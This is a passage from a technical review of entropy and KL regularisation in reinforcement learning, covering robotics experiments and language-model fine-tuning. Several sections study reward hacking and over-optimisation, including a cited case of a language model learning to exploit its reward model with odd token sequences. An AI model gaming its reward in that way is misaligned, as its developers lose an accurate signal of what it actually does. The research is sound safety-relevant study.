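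When actions are continuous, a uniform distribution over an interval of length ℓ has entropy log ℓ, which is negative when ℓ < 1. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, the two states compare as follows.

| | Good state | Doomed state |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward from the best actions | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Length of the interval of best actions | 0.2 | 2 |
| Entropy of using that interval evenly | −1.61 | 0.69 |
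| Soft value | −0.62 | −0.30 |

The doomed state has the higher soft value, so the agent prefers it. (The paper reports −0.60 and −0.30 because it discounts the rewards at a slightly different point.) The agent has learned the task, and if placed in the good state, it would choose a number in the right interval almost every time. It avoids the good state because succeeding there requires choosing with very little randomness.

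The exact softmax policy picks the doomed half 58% of the time. Soft actor-critic, whose policy has only one peak, centred that peak on the doomed half and failed in almost every run. PPO without an entropy bonus learned to choose the good half.

In this example, the agent prefers the good state if the temperature τ is below 0.86. If the interval of successful actions were a hundred times shorter, τ would have to be below 0.29. A temperature that suits most of a task can therefore be too high at the few moments that require precision.

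Zhang, Chang and Gao generalise the example. They insert an intermediate state between any chosen state in an MDP and each of its possible next states. In each intermediate state, some actions continue as before and others end the run. Widening the interval of actions that end the run raises the intermediate state's soft value. An ordinary agent ignores these actions as long as ending the run is worth less than continuing. They conclude that this construction can make the best entropy-regularised policy follow any distribution in the chosen state, and that applying it to every state can reduce the policy's return to that of the worst policy.

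This conclusion is too broad, because the intermediate states can separate two actions only if the actions lead to different next states. If two actions have the same reward and next state, a softmax policy gives them equal probability whatever happens later. The construction works when each action leads to its own next state, which is enough to show that the loss can be very large.

### Vehicles, quadrotors and a quadruped

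To see whether this happens in realistic tasks, Zhang, Chang and Gao compared soft actor-critic with PPO on three simulated machines, which were a vehicle following a curved path at high speed, a quadrotor following a path, and a four-legged robot with eight joints. Over five random seeds, PPO did better on all three. Soft actor-critic learned to fly a simplified quadrotor in which the agent controlled only total thrust and pitch, but it always failed when the agent controlled four independent rotors, while PPO still succeeded.

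In one state, the vehicle was about to leave its path. An ordinary value estimate trained on the same data was highest for braking and steering back, within a small region of the possible actions. The soft value was highest for driving on, because the agent could act more randomly once it was off the path. PPO braked and steered.

Soft actor-critic and PPO differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot alone show that entropy caused the failures. Modified versions of soft actor-critic and soft Q-learning test this more directly. They learn both the soft and the ordinary values, and use the ordinary ones in states where the two disagree strongly.

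| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, τ = 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| Soft actor-critic, τ adjusted during training | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| Soft actor-critic, modified | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 | −6,083 | 2,998 |
| Soft Q-learning, modified | −2,078 | −4,499 | 3,116 |

The modification improved both algorithms on the vehicle and the quadrotor, but the scores varied a lot between runs. If the reported spread is over five runs, the vehicle's improvement with soft actor-critic is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the quadrotor's is about two. Adjusting the temperature during training did not solve the problem, because the same temperature still applied to every state.

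Soft actor-critic did better than PPO on three other tasks: the hopper, a two-link arm that has to swing upright, and a point that has to get round a wall. In the wall task, PPO learned to stop in front of the wall because approaching the goal earned a reward. The entropy bonus kept soft actor-critic trying larger moves until it found the ends of the wall. The wall was there throughout training, so this result is evidence that entropy helps exploration, but not that it makes the agent robust to new obstacles.

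### Making failure expensive

A larger penalty for failure would also correct the agent in the small example. If the penalty were 1.33 instead of 1, the agent would be indifferent between the two states. If it were 10, the agent would choose the doomed state only about 0.02% of the time. But at τ = 10, even a penalty of 10 is too small, and the doomed state again has the higher soft value.

Massiani and colleagues prove a general version of this for MDPs with finitely many states and deterministic dynamics. For any temperature, a large enough penalty makes every unsafe action as unlikely as the designer wants, and brings the rest of the policy as close as desired to the best entropy-regularised policy that never fails. A softmax policy always leaves unsafe actions some probability, whereas without entropy a finite penalty can rule them out completely. An agent that takes only the softmax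 policy's most likely action is also safe once the penalty is large enough.

The required penalty may be hard to guess. If the agent incurs it only at the moment of failure, the required penalty can grow exponentially with the time between the last chance to avoid failure and the failure itself. At γ = 0.95, discounting over 50 steps shrinks a penalty thirteenfold. If failure ends the run, the agent also loses all future entropy bonuses, which acts as an additional penalty that grows with the temperature.

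Massiani and colleagues used such penalties in their noise tests on the leaning pendulum and the hopping robot. The results are good evidence that entropy makes agents robust to disturbances of their actions. The table shows the share of episodes without failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 test episodes each.

| τ | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
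|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% |

The pendulum's motor has a range of −2 to 2, so the strongest noise was as large as the agent's largest possible action. At τ = 0.8 the agent still avoided failure in most episodes, while the agent with the lowest temperature failed in every episode. These differences are much too large to be due to chance. The hopper's results varied more between runs. Also, a hopper that stands still counts as a success because it doesn't fall.

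The theorem covers the penalties, but robustness to noise is an experimental finding. It depends on the danger lying where safe actions are scarce, as it does for a leaning pendulum. In the room with 100 buttons, the danger lies where safe actions are plentiful. Massiani and colleagues advise designers who want this robustness not to lower the temperature towards zero during training, which is common practice.

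### Reward errors that are linked across states

The exact equivalence for changed rewards depends on how the designer describes the error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies an agent trained on a proxy reward known only to correlate with the true reward. The designer has a reference policy, such as existing practice, and knows the correlation ρ between the two rewards over the situations that this policy encounters. The danger is reward hacking, in which the agent raises the proxy reward but does worse than the reference policy on the true reward.

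Scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a part that does not correlate with the proxy. The adversary chooses that part to be as bad as possible for the new policy, and the guaranteed change in the true reward is

ρ × E[proxy] − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − E[proxy]²),

where the expectations use the new policy. The quantity χ² measures how far its visits to states and actions depart from those of the reference policy.

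Suppose the reference policy takes three actions equally often, with proxy rewards of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the new policy always takes the first. Then χ² is 2. If the correlation ρ between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8, the new policy is certain to improve the true reward by at least 0.56, but if ρ is 0.4, it may reduce it by as much as 0.16. The new policy is guaranteed not to reduce the true reward only if ρ is at least 0.5.

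The correct penalty here contains the expected proxy reward, so no bonus that depends on the policy alone can reproduce it. The guarantee also doesn't cover actions that the reference policy never takes, because the correlation gives no information about their true rewards. On five simulated tasks, Liu, Sun and Zheng's method had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalised only departure from the reference policy.

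Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an adversary may waste effort on reward changes that don't affect how policies compare. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ changes every policy's return by the same amount, because over a whole run the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. Standard uncertainty sets contain many rewards that differ only in this way. The researchers keep one reward from each such group, and prove that this leaves every policy's worst case unchanged if Φ is zero at the starting state.

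For policy entropy and KL penalties, the equivalence between the regularised objective and the worst case is again exact. The representative reward gives every policy the same return as the original reward, so the objective and the best policy are unchanged. Any benefit must therefore come from easier learning.

On eight tasks, including simulated robots and two Atari games, the method raised the scores of PPO agents with an entropy bonus by 9% to 38%. In another test, a walking robot was trained on rewards corrupted by random shifts, which could make walking backwards rewarding, and then tested on the true reward. With uncorrupted rewards, the new method scored 3,386 and standard entropy regularisation 2,862. At the largest shift, they scored −188 and −260, so neither gave useful protection against an error of that size.

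## 2022 to 2026: KL penalties and risk measures in language-model training

Language-model training uses a KL penalty mainly to guard against errors in the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer, and the language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. With too much of this training, it may produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this over-optimisation.

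To prevent it, the usual objective for each prompt is

E[r(y)] − τ KL(π, π_ref),

where r(y) is the learned reward for answer y and π_ref is a reference model, often the language model before this stage of training. (Most of this literature writes β for τ.) The reward arrives at the end of the answer, while the penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, applies to each token, the short piece of text that the model adds at each step.

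The same rearrangement as for an entropy bonus gives the best policy, a softmax that starts from the reference model's probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

### One inflated reward

The theorem about changed rewards turns this objective into a guarantee. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates answer y. For every policy,

true reward ≥ E[r(y)] − τ KL(π, π_ref) − τ log Σ π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/τ).

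The last term is at most zero for errors inside the adversary's set, and larger errors reduce the guarantee. Suppose there are three possible answers and the reward model badly overrates one.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| good | 29% | 2 | 2 |
| nonsense | 1% | 0 | 4 |

The reference model has a true reward of 1.28. Training has these effects:

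| τ | Chance of nonsense | Learned reward | True reward | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.82 | 1.35 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 3.07 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

This error lies outside the adversary's set at every τ, because the reward model overrates one answer without underrating any other. The last term of the bound therefore always lowers the guarantee, by amounts ranging from 0.12 at τ = 2 to 1.71 at τ = 0.5. The guarantee holds at every τ, but at τ = 0.5 it is far below the reference model's reward without any training. A designer who does not know Δ cannot calculate the guarantee in advance.

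Experimental results are mixed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) associates smaller KL penalties with more reward hacking, as the example suggests. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar reward hacking at penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. That study trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from one language model and used a stronger one to check the results. A penalty can easily be too weak to matter, and at τ = 0.1 the model in the example would answer with nonsense almost every time.

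A penalty that depends only on distance from the reference model also ignores which rewards are doubtful. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use a reward model that gives a distribution of possible rewards for each answer. Their pessimistic version replaces the reward with

−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)],

which is entropic risk with coefficient 1/τ. If the reward for nonsense is equally likely to be 0 or 4, its mean is 2, but at τ = 1 its entropic risk is 0.68. Using the entropic risk lowers the chance of nonsense from 1.8% to 0.5%. This works only if the reward model recognises that it is unsure.

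*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards solutions where small changes in the model's parameters make little difference. It finds that the reward tends to be more accurate for these solutions, and reports better results than with a KL penalty in several language tasks.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential in x.

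The construction takes all answers with a learned reward above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. Since each of these answers has a reward above t, the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about (c/t) log(c/(t × p)), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. If the reward has a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

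Suppose the learned reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1, which gives an average of 1.5 under the reference model.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 16.5 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.034 | about 1,500 |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 0.0052 | about 150,000 |

The learned reward grows without limit while the policy becomes almost identical to the reference model. If true utility is light-tailed, its average must then return to the reference model's level despite the high learned reward. In the guarantee above, the last term is infinite for heavy-tailed errors at every τ, so raising the penalty does not help.

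Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering τ raises true utility without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit. The softmax factor exp((utility + error)/τ) splits into one factor for utility and one for error, so the error does not interfere with selecting useful answers.

Whether errors are independent of utility matters a great deal here. In one of their examples, utility is normally distributed. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but on middling answers it makes normally distributed errors with twice the standard deviation of utility. These errors average zero at every level of utility, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting for an extreme score gives an average utility of zero.

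To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, although one of the random-token tests was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about the two reward models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and real errors are probably not independent of utility.

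Tails can also become heavier during training. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tested a language model that learned to attack its reward model with odd token sequences. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the score from a separate, more trusted reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, which react more strongly to large increases in probability, that score usually rose and levelled off.

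### A chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) under the new policy, minus 1. For the first policy in the heavy-tailed example it is about 100,000, while the KL divergence is 0.15. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π_ref to π can raise the average error by at most

√(chi-squared divergence × variance of the error under π_ref).

This bound needs only a finite variance, which many heavy-tailed distributions have. If the variance is infinite, it gives no protection.

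Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply this idea to learning from a fixed set of human comparisons. They modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that uses the softmax formula backwards. Since the formula links each reward to log(π/π_ref), DPO can fit the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) with

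π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref),

which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty alone can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/τ). With the combined penalty, the factor is at most about 1 + R/τ, up to a constant. At R/τ = 10, these are 22,000 and 11.

In the three-answer example, the combined penalty at τ = 0.5 reduces the chance of nonsense from 59% to 5% and raises the true reward from 0.72 to 1.45. With the KL penalty alone, the true reward does not exceed about 1.37 at any τ, whereas the combined penalty reaches 1.64 at τ = 0.2.

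The guarantee compares χPO with any chosen policy. Let C be 1 plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. With n preference comparisons, χPO falls short of that policy's true reward by at most a constant times √(C/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the largest C of any policy the model could represent, including policies that exploit answers missing from the data.

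The proof compares how fast the reward error and the penalty grow. If ε is the typical error on the reference model's answers, the learned policy's reward can be wrong by about ε√(1 + D), where D is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. The penalty subtracts τD, which eventually grows faster than the error, so the error exceeds the penalty by at most about ε + ε²/τ, however far the policy moves. A KL penalty may grow too slowly to cancel the error.

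The theorem assumes that the model can represent the best policy for the combined penalty and that the rewards implied by its policies stay within a fixed range. It also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one answer depend exponentially on the difference in reward. The required number of comparisons contains the factor exp(4R), which is almost 9 million at R = 4. Huang and colleagues regard such exponential growth as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model. They also prove that no method can achieve a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

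They tested both methods on summarising online posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the summaries beat a baseline, using GPT-4o as the judge, and averaged the results over three runs.

| τ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

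With the usual settings (first row), the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training runs long or the penalty is weak, which is where over-optimisation should be worst. But these results come from a small model on one task, and even χPO got worse with more training at τ = 0.05.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning

An average reward can also hide rare harmful answers, even if the reward model is accurate. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method based on CVaR. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the algorithm updates it using only the answers with the lowest returns. As in CeSoR, the algorithm uses the whole batch at first and gradually reduces the share to α.

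Each batch mixes easy and hard prompts, so the lowest returns come largely from the hard ones. In the dual representation, an adversary can make any prompt up to 1/α times as common. The method therefore prepares the model for users who send a larger share of toxic prompts than the training data contains. It only approximates the CVaR gradient, because it uses PPO's ordinary value estimate where the exact formula subtracts the value-at-risk.

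The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic test prompts, where higher is better.

| Task and model | Standard RLHF | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Positive film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Non-toxic comments (Jigsaw), GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Non-toxic text (RealToxicityPrompts), GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity improvements are large compared with the variation over three runs. The GPT-2 review result is less certain, at about two standard errors, and GPT-J had only one run. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 on the review task. The results are averages over hard prompts, so they don't show whether rare toxic answers to ordinary prompts became rarer.

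Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, measure CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt instead. They also make α an input to the language model, so one model can serve several risk levels. A second network learns the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. They trained a 70-million-parameter model at five risk levels and tested it at levels in between. The table compares it with models trained at a single level with Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

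| Training | Harmlessness, CVaR at 0.2 | Harmlessness, CVaR at 0.8 | Positive reviews, CVaR at 0.2 | Positive reviews, CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| fixed α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| fixed α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On harmlessness, training at α = 0.1 gave better results than training at 0.9, even when measured by CVaR at 0.8, so the more cautious training had no visible drawback. The review results show a trade-off, but those scores varied by about 0.25 between runs. All the scores come from automatic classifiers. Scores from a separate language-model judge broadly matched them, but Liu and colleagues did not use human raters.

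These differences are surprising because α should not matter in theory. At the softmax optimum, the reward minus the KL penalty is the same for every answer. In the three-answer example at τ = 1, it is 1.52 for the ordinary answer, the good one and the nonsense. Because this quantity is constant, its CVaR equals its mean at every α. CVaR can never exceed the mean, and the softmax policy has the highest mean, so it also maximises CVaR at every α. A similar argument applies if the CVaR covers all prompts together. The measured differences must therefore come from something else, such as the model's limited size, incomplete training or changes in the penalty's weight, and risk aversion here mainly affects which mistakes an imperfect model makes.

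CVaR also does not correct errors in the reward model. If the reward model mistakenly gives a harmful answer a high reward, that answer never enters the low-reward tail that training tries to improve.

### Risk-seeking for reasoning models

In mathematics and programming, software can often check answers, so the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no reward model is needed. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This tends to raise pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, but it can lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, because the model concentrates on a few familiar approaches.

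Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, encourage exploration by reversing the sign of entropic risk. Their objective is

(1/β) log E[exp(β × reward)],

which approaches the best possible reward as β grows. In the update, each answer gets the weight

(1/β) × (exp(β × reward)/E[exp(β × reward)] − 1).

With 16 answers to a problem, the weights are as follows.

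| Correct answers | Weight of a correct answer, GRPO | β = 2 | Weight of a wrong answer, GRPO | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 0.94 | 2.14 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.94 | −0.43 |

(The GRPO columns leave out the division by the standard deviation that the original version includes.) Training thus shifts its effort towards hard problems.

A risk-seeking agent usually overestimates how likely good outcomes are, but here the randomness comes from the model's own sampling, which training can change. Jiang and colleagues demonstrate the benefit in an example with 100 actions, where the policy starts near an action with reward 0.6 and far from the best action, which has reward 1. Ordinary training stays at 0.6, while training with β of 4 or more finds the best action. They also prove that a very large β slows learning.

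The next table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

For two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the risk-seeking version did better than GRPO but still solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had many attempts. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to sometimes solved under the risk-seeking version, and 3% went the other way. There was also some loss of reliability, as 3% of problems went from always solved to usually solved and 1% went the other way.

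### Training without the KL penalty

Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets it to zero, arguing that the penalty can hurt performance when the reward is exact. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, also removes the penalty, which risks letting the model drift into incoherent answers.

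DAPO instead keeps answers varied by raising the limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability. PPO and GRPO typically stop rewarding an update once it has raised a token's probability by 20%, so a token at 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, while one at 0.9 can approach 1. *DAPO* (2025) found that entropy fell quickly under this limit, and raised it so that rare tokens could gain more probability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adopted the same change for longer training. The theorems about changed rewards do not apply to this method, because it changes the update without adding an entropy or KL term to the objective.

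Other 2026 results favour keeping the penalty, at least for a while. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters. Entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed when the penalty was removed, while the run with the penalty remained stable. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries. Without the penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. A small penalty that faded during training prevented this early collapse, and accuracy kept improving for longer.

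When rewards are exact, the KL penalty mainly affects which correct answers the model chooses. Suppose the reference model uses one correct method 20% of the time and another 10% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Any mixture of the two correct methods has an expected reward of 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a very small KL penalty leads the trained model to use them in the reference model's proportions, here two to one. According to the analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained without the penalty ends up using only the method that was more common at the start. The penalty therefore preserves variety, but at such a small τ it offers almost no protection against a wrong reward.

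That protection matters more when nobody can check the answers and the model learns from its own judgements. One such method rewards each answer that matches the majority of the model's answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that the KL penalty encourages the model to change only its final answer, because changing the reasoning would incur a penalty on many more tokens. If the reference model gives the majority answer 60% of the time after some piece of reasoning, always giving it adds 0.51 to the KL divergence. At τ = 0.005, the penalty is about 0.003, while the reward rises by 0.4, whether or not the majority is right. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested a penalty of that size on a 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded for its own certainty, and found that it delayed but did not prevent the collapse.
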